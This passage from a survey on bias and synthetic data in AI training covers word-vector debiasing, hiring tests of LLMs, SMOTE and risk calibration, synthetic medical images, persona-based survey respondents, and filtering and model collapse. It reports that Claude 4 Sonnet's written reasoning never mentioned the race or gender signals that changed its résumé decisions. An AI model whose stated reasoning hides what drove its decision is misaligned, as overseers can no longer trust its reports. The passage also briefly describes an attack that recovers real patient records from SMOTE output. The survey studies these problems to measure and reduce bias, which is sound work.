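which is positive if the word lies towards "he" and negative if it lies towards "she". A method from 2016 changed the vectors so that this was zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. Another, from 2018, trained new vectors that concentrated most of the gender information in one number, which users could then leave out. Both greatly reduced the measured bias without hurting performance on standard tests.

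Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors and sorted their debiased versions into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5 percent of the time for the first method and 85.6 percent for the second. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 88.9 percent of them for the first method and 96.5 percent for the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

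"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that sorts résumés could therefore learn to mark down such words as a group without using any explicitly gendered ones.

Some of this grouping is harmless. For example, the most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related by meaning. Neither method rewrote text, so the experiment doesn't show that swapping fails in the same way. But swapping has a similar limitation, since it balances the pronouns around "nurse" but leaves "caregiver" unchanged.

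### Explicit and implicit tests

Language models can also pass direct tests of bias but fail indirect ones. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 questions that invite a stereotype but lack the information needed to answer. About 98 percent of the time, GPT-4 correctly replied that there wasn't enough information.

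They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two group names after each. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities and arts, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and maths. The bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. In another example, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested showed bias.

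The models also made biased decisions. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and that Ben lead one on management. It was less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it usually agreed that a female student should study science.

A forced comparison can turn a slight preference into the same choice every time, so it detects associations well but may exaggerate how much they matter elsewhere. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their decision tasks mirror the association test, which limits how well the tasks represent real decisions.

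*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without the post-training meant to make it safe. When asked directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative words, the base model gave biased responses 49.6 percent of the time and the post-trained model 8.1 percent. But when the models had to assign "black" or "white" to such words, the base model's responses were biased 64.1 percent of the time and the post-trained model's 91.4 percent, compared with a neutral rate of 50 percent.

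Sun and colleagues found that after post-training, the smaller 8B model represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours when the context was ambiguous. They suggest that this kept its safety training from taking effect. When they altered its internal state to represent race, biased associations fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, however, the post-trained 70B model gave biased responses only 38.5 percent of the time, a lean in the opposite direction. The model may be interpreting "black" as a colour, in which case the 91.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how it would treat a person called DeShawn.

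### Realistic hiring prompts

Hiring tests measure treatment more directly because they compare decisions about candidates who differ only in a name or another sign of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four instructions telling models not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the instructions nearly eliminated differences in interview rates.

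Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any bias the added details caused favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

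Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) likewise found that telling models to ignore race or gender doesn't offset the bias and occasionally backfires. Models made fairer decisions when they could consult a copy of themselves that had never seen that information.

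These failed fixes were instructions, so they aren't direct evidence against training on swapped text. But developers who trained a model on swapped résumés and tested it only with simple prompts could miss the same problem.

### When groups should be treated differently

All of these tests count a difference between groups as an error, but sometimes the difference is correct. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude wrongly saying that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The paper reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically.

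They wrote eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In each benchmark, half the questions require distinguishing between groups, and half require treating them alike. One legal question is about which group a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to, and the right answer is Reform Jews.

They use two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, and W the number on which it singles one out when it should have treated both alike. Then

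difference awareness = A / 1,000
contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that picks the right group on every question in the first half, but also picks a group on every question in the second half, would score 1 on difference awareness and only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues then told three of the larger models to avoid bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some correct factual answers became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was.

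Four of the eight benchmarks test facts, and the other four depend on values. One question in the second group is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and the benchmark's answer is yes. Someone who opposes affirmative action would not consider a different answer a failure. Factual errors are harder to dispute, and training on the swapped sentence about voting would teach a model to make that kind of error.

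Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models may recognise these differences but default to equal treatment when they have to judge the situation and answer in one step. They had ten models first decide whether the groups should be treated differently and then answer the question, which gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They used only the four benchmarks that depend on values, so the result doesn't show whether the same approach corrects factual errors.

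### The case for narrow fixes

A company that screens résumés needs equally qualified candidates to have equal chances of an interview. The company may not mind if its model still associates "nurse" with "caregiver", as long as this doesn't affect the decisions.

Karvonen and Marks provide good evidence that a narrow fix can achieve this. They used synthetic scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions to find the directions in a model's internal state that correspond to race and gender. For each direction u, with b as the midpoint between the two groups, they changed the internal state v to

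v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

so that every candidate sits at the midpoint. This resembles the 2016 method for word vectors, but Karvonen and Marks judged it by decisions about real résumés instead of by the direction itself. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and were usually under 1 point. The edit also reduced bias when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard University's. That is the sort of indirect cue Gonen and Goldberg were worried about. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

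The synthetic examples here were used to locate the directions, not for training. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on pairs. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each as invariant (both should get the same response), dependent (the response requires the group information) or agnostic (either is acceptable). In the main experiment they trained only on invariant pairs, which excludes bad swaps. They acknowledge that people can disagree about the labels.

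The reward model they used for RL was itself biased, and gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. To get around this, they compared responses under the same prompt. If x is the prompt about a woman, y a response to it and y′ a response to the matching prompt about a man, the training penalises

(average reward of y under x − average reward of swapped y′ under x)²

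where "swapped" means that y′ now refers to a woman. A second term does the same under the man's prompt. Any bonus the reward model gives to every response under one prompt cancels out.

Demir and colleagues started from a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they had fine-tuned only on text without references to people. Ordinary RL made the model more helpful but more biased. The paired reward made it about as helpful as ordinary RL did, and LLM judges rated its advice and tone as more consistent across groups, but the model was still more biased than before RL. Another version, which trained the model to predict the same next words for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but much worse on open-ended responses, where it inserted irrelevant remarks about the person's group.

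Hiring decisions by commercial models have also changed since 2023. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and, in a similar test, men by 1.92. No later model significantly favoured white names or men. Most favoured Black names, women or both, by up to 3.01 points for Black names and 5.80 for women, but GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either test.

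Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the trend, though they had no access to the training data and tested only one model from 2023. Their prompts were also short and asked for a one-word answer, without the details about company culture that brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

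## Adding synthetic cases for under-represented groups

When a group is nearly absent from the data, as women were from the emergency calls, developers need new cases and may generate them if they can't collect them. They can add synthetic rows to a table of patient records, generate X-rays of patients of a chosen age and sex, or have a language model write as a member of the group. However, the generator also has few real cases from that group to learn from.

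### Interpolating between rare cases

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, dates from 2002 and works on tables of numbers. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite it, about half of them outside computer science. To make a new case, SMOTE takes a rare case x, finds the five rare cases most similar to it, picks one of them, z, at random, and places the new case on the line between the two:

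new case = x + λ(z − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose x is a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150, and z is aged 70 with a blood pressure of 170. If λ is 0.3, the new patient is 63 and has a blood pressure of 156. The new patient also gets the diagnosis that x and z share, although no such person exists to examine. Plain SMOTE can even produce someone with 1.3 pregnancies.

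SMOTE places each new case on a line between two existing ones, so it cannot add a kind of patient missing from the data. These lines can also be used to identify the real patients at their ends. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that looks for points where at least three of the lines meet. Every record it recovered from the synthetic data was real, and on average it found 85 percent of the real rare cases.

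SMOTE can also invalidate a test if developers run it before setting the test cases aside, because some of the synthetic training cases will then be blends of test cases. More than 20 studies of preterm birth reported nearly perfect predictions, but performance fell sharply when other researchers split the data before running SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a sample of 110 papers that 37 percent of applications contain this mistake.

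### Why balancing a disease inflates the risks

Developers often add rare cases until they make up half of the training data. This changes the risks that the model reports, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. For a patient with features x,

odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × [P(disease) / P(no disease)]

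The first factor compares how common these features are among sick and healthy people. The second is the odds of disease in the whole population. If 5 percent of people have the disease, the second factor is 5/95, or 1/19. In the balanced data it is 50/50, or 1. If the added cases have the same mix of features as the real ones, the first factor stays the same, so a model that fits the balanced data will estimate everyone's odds of disease at 19 times the correct value.

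A patient whose true risk is 10 percent has odds of 1/9. The model multiplies these odds by 19 to get 19/9, which is a probability of 19/28, or about 68 percent.

| True risk | Risk shown after balancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |

To correct a displayed risk q, developers divide its odds by 19 again:

corrected risk = q / (q + 19(1 − q))

For the patient shown 68 percent, this brings the estimate back to 10 percent. The factor depends on how common the disease is where the model will be used. It would be 49 in a clinic where 2 percent of patients have the disease.

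Balancing changes who falls above a fixed cutoff, but not the order in which the model ranks patients. After balancing, a 50 percent cutoff selects everyone whose true risk is above 5 percent, so the model catches more of the sick patients and seems to have improved. The developers could have selected the same people without balancing the data by lowering the cutoff to 5 percent.

### What happens to real risk predictions

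In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They changed only the balance of the training data, by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or using SMOTE. None of the methods systematically improved the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher risk than a random healthy one, and SMOTE lowered it by a median of 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

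The results on one of Andersen and colleagues' datasets match the derivation almost exactly. Of 4,407 patients with chest pain, 11.1 percent had obstructive coronary artery disease, so balancing should multiply the predicted odds by 8. On their logarithmic scale, this is an overestimate of 2.08. A simple regression model trained on duplicated cases was off by 2.08, and one trained with SMOTE by 2.05. Without balancing, the error was 0.05. The AUC was 0.76 for all three models.

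The correction works less well when SMOTE changes the features of the rare cases as well as their number. In a dataset where 4 percent of people had undiagnosed diabetes, the formula predicted an overestimate of 3.18 in the log-odds, but a tree-based model trained with SMOTE overestimated them by only 1.81. Dividing the model's odds by 24, as the formula requires, would therefore make the risks too low. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) also found that the formula corrected risk estimates after undersampling but not after SMOTE. Recalibration did correct them after SMOTE. It uses real cases kept out of training to learn a curve from the model's scores to the rates at which people actually had the condition. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061, and recalibration reduced it to 0.021.

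Liu considers the drawbacks of SMOTE small enough to accept for better discrimination between classes. But in four of the five datasets, the rare class already made up 24 to 35 percent of cases, so there was little imbalance to correct. The fifth dataset had only 34 cases of the rare class.

SMOTE does help some models: in a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets that Intharah and colleagues discuss, it raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include the stronger tree ensembles that are now common. When Intharah and colleagues tested two of these, SMOTE didn't improve their AUC, and a tuned cutoff gave a better balance between catching sick patients and clearing healthy ones. Andersen and colleagues tried only equal proportions, so a milder adjustment might do less damage. Still, there is little reason to start with SMOTE when a doctor will read the model's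 output as a probability.

### Generating cases for a chosen group

Developers can also balance the groups without changing how common the disease is in the data. They train a generator on examples labelled with both diagnosis and group, then request cases of, for example, women with fluid in the lungs.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic cases for under-represented groups using diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. They first trained the diffusion models on labelled images, and on unlabelled ones where they had them. They then sampled new images, keeping each diagnosis as common as before, and trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together. They tested the classifier on images like the training data and on images from other hospitals or countries.

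The chest X-ray experiment used 201,055 images from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another. Synthetic images raised the average AUC for five conditions by 5.2 percent and reduced the performance gap between the sexes by 44.6 percent. The generator in this experiment received only the diagnosis, so deliberate balancing of the sexes can't explain the smaller gap.

The skin images are a more direct test. Ktena and colleagues removed images until the training set had at most 100 from the less common sex, then had the generator produce both sexes equally often. On Australian images, the classifier detected 63.5 percent more of the high-risk conditions, mostly cancers, than the baseline did, and the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. On images like the training data, it detected 27.3 percent more. The Australian result needs qualifying because the generator had trained on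 unlabelled images from that collection, and the sex that was rare in training was the more common one there.

On tissue slides from a new hospital, a model trained with synthetic slides was 48.5 percent more accurate than one trained without augmentation. But it was only 3.2 percent more accurate than a model trained on real slides with randomly altered colours, a change that takes almost no effort.

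Synthetic data can match a disease's overall prevalence in the real population but not its prevalence within each group. Suppose the disease affects 2 percent of women and 8 percent of men, in a population that is half women. If the generator produces equal numbers of women and men for every diagnosis, 5 percent of the synthetic patients of each sex have the disease. A classifier that can recognise a patient's sex and is trained only on these images would estimate the odds of disease at about 2.6 times the true odds for women and 0.6 times for men. Mixing in real images would reduce this error. Ktena and colleagues measured accuracy and gaps between groups, neither of which would reveal the error.

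Some methods remove such differences on purpose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, had a language model write table records as text, such as "age is 20", and trained it to weaken the link between attributes like gender and outcomes like income. In one version, the chance that a synthetic person has a high income is

λ × (rate for everyone) + (1 − λ) × (rate for that person's group)

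If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women have high incomes, and the two groups are the same size, setting λ to 0.5 changes the shares to 25 and 15 percent. Setting it to 1 makes both 20 percent. That may be what a bank wants when it trains a model to assess loans, but an economist who used the same records to study pay would find no gap between men and women. Li and colleagues acknowledge that breaking the link between sex and income alters the distribution, and they add a penalty for moving too far from the original. How much to adjust the data depends on what the developers think the proportions should be.

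### Training on synthetic images first

Two later studies suggest that synthetic images help more if the model trains on them first and then on real images. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues built a generator called RoentGen-v2 and used it to make 565,154 chest X-rays. For each real report, they requested an image with the same findings for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. On test images from five institutions, training on a mix of the synthetic images and about 66,000 real X-rays raised the average AUC by 2.7 percent over training on the real ones alone. Training on the synthetic images before the real ones raised it by 6.5 percent.

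Training on synthetic images first also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between the best- and worst-served groups by 19.3 percent on average. The gap in AUC shrank less consistently. For groups defined by sex and age, it fell in three collections but rose from 0.295 to 0.315 in a fourth, PadChest. For groups defined by sex and race, it stayed at 0.149 on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

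Asian patients had the fewest real X-rays, at 2,452. Moroianu and colleagues used classifiers to reject synthetic images that didn't match the requested sex, race or age, and kept about 98,000 for Asian patients, compared with nearly 156,000 for each other group. On the hospital's own test set, results improved significantly for seven of the eight groups defined by sex and race, but not for Asian women. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that a generator is least useful for the group with the least data.

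Moroianu and colleagues didn't test an equally large synthetic set with the original proportions, so the gains might come from training on more chest X-rays. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues made this comparison in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), using lung scans of people with and without COVID-19. Balanced synthetic images worked better than those with the original proportions, however many real images they added afterwards.

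They also compared ways of combining 40,000 balanced synthetic images with a few hundred real ones. The score here runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect:

| Training data | Average score | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as beating the full real dataset with a hundredth of the real data. But they had trained the generator on another 62,829 real images, so a hospital with only 585 images could not repeat this by itself. The balance by age is also doubtful, because a classifier recovered the requested age group from only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with a fifth for guessing among the five groups.

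### Asking a model to speak for a group

For text, the usual method is to give a language model a persona, such as "a 70-year-old woman from Leeds", and have it write or answer as that person. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to misportray groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. Part of the problem is that text about a group isn't always written by its members, and a model that favours likely continuations will keep producing the most typical answers.

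*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured the flattening in survey answers. The researchers built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real person in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes with those of the real people. Those attributes accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the real people's answers. In the synthetic answers, the variation due to the persona equaled 47 percent of the total variation among real people for GPT-5-mini, and 62 percent for Gemini. If older people are slightly more likely to hold some opinion, the models tend to treat it as the rule for older people.

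Generating more answers doesn't fix this. Running the same persona repeatedly added only 12 percent of the variation among real people that their attributes didn't explain. Getting the proportions right doesn't fix it either. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a set of personas can match the population by sex, age and region and still give biased answers if the personas within each group answer differently from real people.

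Personas can also move errors from one group to another. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with more than 70,000 real answers from Americans. Adding demographic details to the prompt did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse, and the effects varied across subgroups.

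These studies looked at opinions, and symptoms may be different. But a developer who generates a thousand emergency calls from women should check whether the calls describe different cases or repeat the same textbook account of a woman's heart attack, because the number of women in the dataset will be the same either way.

### The charge of diversity-washing

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) calls it "diversity-washing" when synthetic data make a dataset look diverse without including more of the people it is supposed to represent. One of its examples is an evaluation of face recognition that used synthetic faces. If the generator draws dark-skinned faces badly, such a test can contain thousands of them and still be a poor measure of how the system performs on dark-skinned people.

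Whitney and Norman also object that synthetic data can get around consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that trained models on deceptively collected data. A company that generates new data from such records can keep much of their value, while the people the records came from lose any say in how they are used. Whitney and Norman think both problems give more power to the companies that build models.

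Testing on synthetic cases may still be better than relying on a handful of real ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test set with as few as two people in one Black age group, which is too few to estimate a model's accuracy for that group. The paper trains a generator on the whole test set and uses it to produce more members of the small group, on the theory that the generator can use patterns from everyone else. In the paper's experiments, this method estimated performance on small groups more accurately than the real test data alone.

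Ibrahim and colleagues tried the same idea with lung scans. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, synthetic images estimated the score with an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for real images. For larger groups, real images were better, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for synthetic ones. However, they judged both against a large set of real images drawn from a pool, and the generator had trained on about 72 percent of that pool. This gave the synthetic images an advantage that they wouldn't have with new patients.

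Borrowing patterns also fails where the small group differs from everyone else, and those differences are often the reason for testing it separately. Ktena and colleagues defend synthetic images more cautiously. They recommend them only as a complement to collecting more data, and want developers to evaluate the result on real data, ideally collected elsewhere. This addresses the concern about false reassurance fairly well, but not the objection about consent. The attack on SMOTE strengthens that objection because it recovered the records of the minority that the synthetic data were meant to help.

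### The EU rule on sensitive data

European law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. This makes it hard for developers to find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, because they need to know who belongs to it. The EU's AI Act therefore made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. They could process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

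The rule was in Article 10(5), which the European Commission proposed to amend in its Digital Omnibus, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and asked legislators to keep the strict necessity requirement, the National Law Review reported. The final agreement restored the requirement, according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq.

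The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The exception is now in a new Article 4a, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the legal basis as extended. But the test involving synthetic data remains one of the conditions for providers of high-risk systems, who must meet all of them, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

The condition is hard to apply because generating synthetic data can require the kind of data that the rule is meant to protect. Moroianu and colleagues, for example, needed real X-rays labelled by race to generate X-rays of Asian patients. A developer could avoid this by using a generator that someone else had trained, but checking whether its images were good enough would usually mean comparing them with images of real patients whose ethnic origin was known.

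## Filtering and mixing the data, and the errors they inherit

Developers filter generated text, much as Moroianu and colleagues filtered their synthetic X-rays, and then decide how much of it to mix with their other training data. Because filters mostly remove faults that are visible in a single example, they can miss other faults that the generator passes on.

### What each kind of filter misses

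The simplest filter is a rule that a program can apply, such as discarding any refusal that contains a date. Rules mostly catch errors of form, so an invented birthday in the right format gets through. Checking against an answer key catches the invented birthday if the key includes the question. But a key usually contains only final answers, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning still passes, and a model trained on that example learns the faulty reasoning too.

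An LLM judge can assess free text but tends to miss errors about facts it hasn't learned. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to detect and classify hallucinations. It correctly identified 74 percent of invented people and things, but only 32 percent of wrongly recalled facts and 17 percent of confusion errors, such as mixing up two events. It often marked the factual errors as free of hallucination. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage raised the F1 score for confusion errors from 27 to 52, but for wrongly recalled facts only from 36 to 38.

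People can check what a judge can't, but usually only in a sample. If a third of the examples are wrong, reading 200 of them estimates the error rate to within about seven percentage points, but the errors in the unread examples remain in the data. A sample can also miss a rare fault entirely. If 1 percent of the examples share a serious fault, a random sample of 200 has about a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none of them.

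Rules, keys and judges also tend to assess examples one at a time, so they can approve many near-copies of one good example. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that variety matters. They needed examples of faults such as toxicity and hallucination to train detectors, so they altered a generator's internal state to push it towards each fault. Pushing harder made the text less varied. Only 41 of the 136 settings they tried produced better detectors than prompting for the fault. A score combining variety, coherence and success at producing the fault tracked the detectors' performance more consistently than coherence and success alone.

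### How a judge's errors reach the labels

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their training data and to filter it. They gave it correct texts and had it insert one of 11 types of hallucination, for example by adding TF-IDF, a word-counting method, to a list of pre-trained language models. GPT-4o then checked each altered text against written criteria, including whether it contained the intended type of error. 82.3 percent of the texts passed, which left about 90,000 examples.

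To build a test set, the researchers checked 1,240 of the examples themselves, apparently after GPT-4o had filtered them. Two people applied the same criteria to each example, and only 66.37 percent passed.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much the filter missed. Out of 1,000 generated examples, GPT-4o would accept 823, of which about 546 would be good and 277 faulty. Even if all 177 rejected examples were faulty, GPT-4o would have caught only 177 of 454 faulty examples, or 39 percent. The estimate is rough because the researchers sampled equally from every task and type of error, not in the proportions used for training, and because an example counted as good only if both people approved it.

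A similar pass rate can also come from much cleaner data. Suppose a generator gets 20 percent of its examples wrong, and a judge accepts 95 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 examples, it accepts 760 correct and 60 wrong, a pass rate of 82 percent, but now only 7 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. In general,

share wrong after filtering = bm / (bm + (1 − b)k)

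where b is the share wrong before filtering, m the share of wrong examples the judge accepts, and k the share of correct examples it accepts. To estimate m and k, people have to check some of the rejected examples as well as the accepted ones. The formula also shows how much the generator matters. If it got 10 percent wrong instead of 20, the same judge would leave about 3 percent wrong.

The errors that survive filtering are also systematic. If the judge shares the generator's misconceptions, as it may when both come from the same model family, it will repeatedly accept the same mistake, and the trained model can learn that mistake as a general rule.

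Filtering made little difference to Xu and colleagues' detector. Its average F1 score across the types was 76.29 when trained on filtered data, compared with 75.65 when trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. This fits the estimate above that filtering reduces the share of faulty examples only from 45 to 34 percent. Many of the faulty examples may also have contained a real hallucination of the wrong type, which would still have some use in training.

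### How much targeted data to mix in

The studies described so far used different shares, such as at most 5 percent in one round of phi-4's DPO and about 13 percent for HypoTermInstruct. The right share also depends on the model, since Shi and colleagues' smallest model needed a larger share than the others to learn to refuse. Developers therefore have to try several shares.

The effect of generated data can depend on whether it replaces real data or is added to it. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of three sizes to answer questions about long texts and to complete short stories. When they kept the total at about 20,000 examples and replaced real ones with generated ones, even a 10 percent generated share made the models worse at predicting real test data. They then kept about 2,000 real examples and added generated ones. This helped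 with question answering, although one model got worse again once the generated share reached about 80 percent. With stories, the models got steadily worse, probably because the generated stories differed from real ones much more than the generated question-answering examples did.

So generated question-and-answer pairs were worse than real ones but better than nothing. A developer who only added generated pairs could have concluded that they were as good as real ones, while one who only replaced real pairs with them could have concluded that they were useless.

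Zhu and colleagues' measure is harder to apply to targeted data, which are designed to differ from real data. People rarely write "I don't know" as the answer to a trivia question, so a model that has learned to do so may predict real answers less well even if it hallucinates less.

The same reasoning applies to testing a repair. Suppose developers add 1,000 refusals to 10,000 ordinary examples, and the model hallucinates less. The extra training might explain this, so they should compare the model with one trained on 11,000 ordinary examples. Alternatively, they can keep the total at 10,000 by replacing 1,000 ordinary examples with refusals. If the model then gets worse at something else, the cause could be either the refusals or the loss of ordinary examples. Training a third model on only the remaining 9,000 ordinary examples would help to tell which.

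General exams are a poor way to look for such damage. After ConfQA's training, for example, the model's MMLU score barely changed, but it lost many correct answers on CRAG. The abilities to watch most closely are those nearest to the new behaviour, such as answering known questions after refusal training. Some losses are less obvious. HypoTermInstruct made base models slightly less safe, and the unanswerable maths problems reduced accuracy on some solvable ones.

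### Model collapse

Some faults in generated data are omissions. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes model collapse as a shift in what models produce, caused by the gradual loss of rare content when they train on the output of earlier models. Suppose one in 1,000 emergency calls mentions jaw pain, and a generator that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 calls. The chance that none mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, a new model trained only on those calls cannot learn about the symptom, and neither can any model trained on its output. After five such rounds, the chance that jaw pain has disappeared is about 73 percent. Real generators tend to favour likely text, so they can lose rare content faster.

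Keeping the real data limits the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a 2024 paper, analyses linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the expected error after the first round. After n rounds of equal size, the error is

replacing the data each round: nE
keeping all earlier data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E

If the error after one round is E, the error after ten rounds is 10E when each round's data replaces the earlier data, and about 1.55E when it is added to the earlier data. When data is added, the error never exceeds 1.65E, because each round's new noise makes up a smaller share of the total. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that when each round replaces the data, the error grows without limit with probability one.

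Not everyone agrees that real data solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even 1 percent of generated data could lead to collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word only for errors that grow without limit, but a model's error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would be with real data alone.

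A developer who generates one set of refusals and mixes it with real data faces little risk of runaway collapse. The risk is greater if each new model becomes the generator for the next, so developers who work this way should keep the original human data in every round. They also need another source for rare cases, because a generator that has lost those cases can't restore them.

### Bias can grow before other scores fall

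Proskurina and colleagues tested whether training on generated text also increases gender bias. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had the latest model write new biographies and trained on those. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography or wrote a new one after reading three human examples. In one version they kept training the same model, and in another they started each round from a fresh one. They also trained a control model repeatedly on the human biographies.

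After each round, the model had to match real biographies to one of two professions, such as nurse or physician. The researchers measured the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women in each profession, then took the root mean square of these gaps. After the initial training on human text, the combined gap was 13.2 points and the model's MMLU score was 42.1.

| Training text | Gap after first synthetic round | Gap at the end | MMLU at the end |
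|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | – | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Continued openings, same model | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Three examples, same model | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Continued openings, fresh model | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Three examples, fresh model | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3 |

The gap grew in the first synthetic round in every version, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With continued openings and the same model, the difference in accuracy between female and male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, even though nearly half of the training text was still written by humans.

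MMLU also fell a long way in the control, where the model trained repeatedly on human text, so repetition explains much of that decline. But it doesn't explain the gap, which stayed between 11 and 13 points there. Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text became more predictable.

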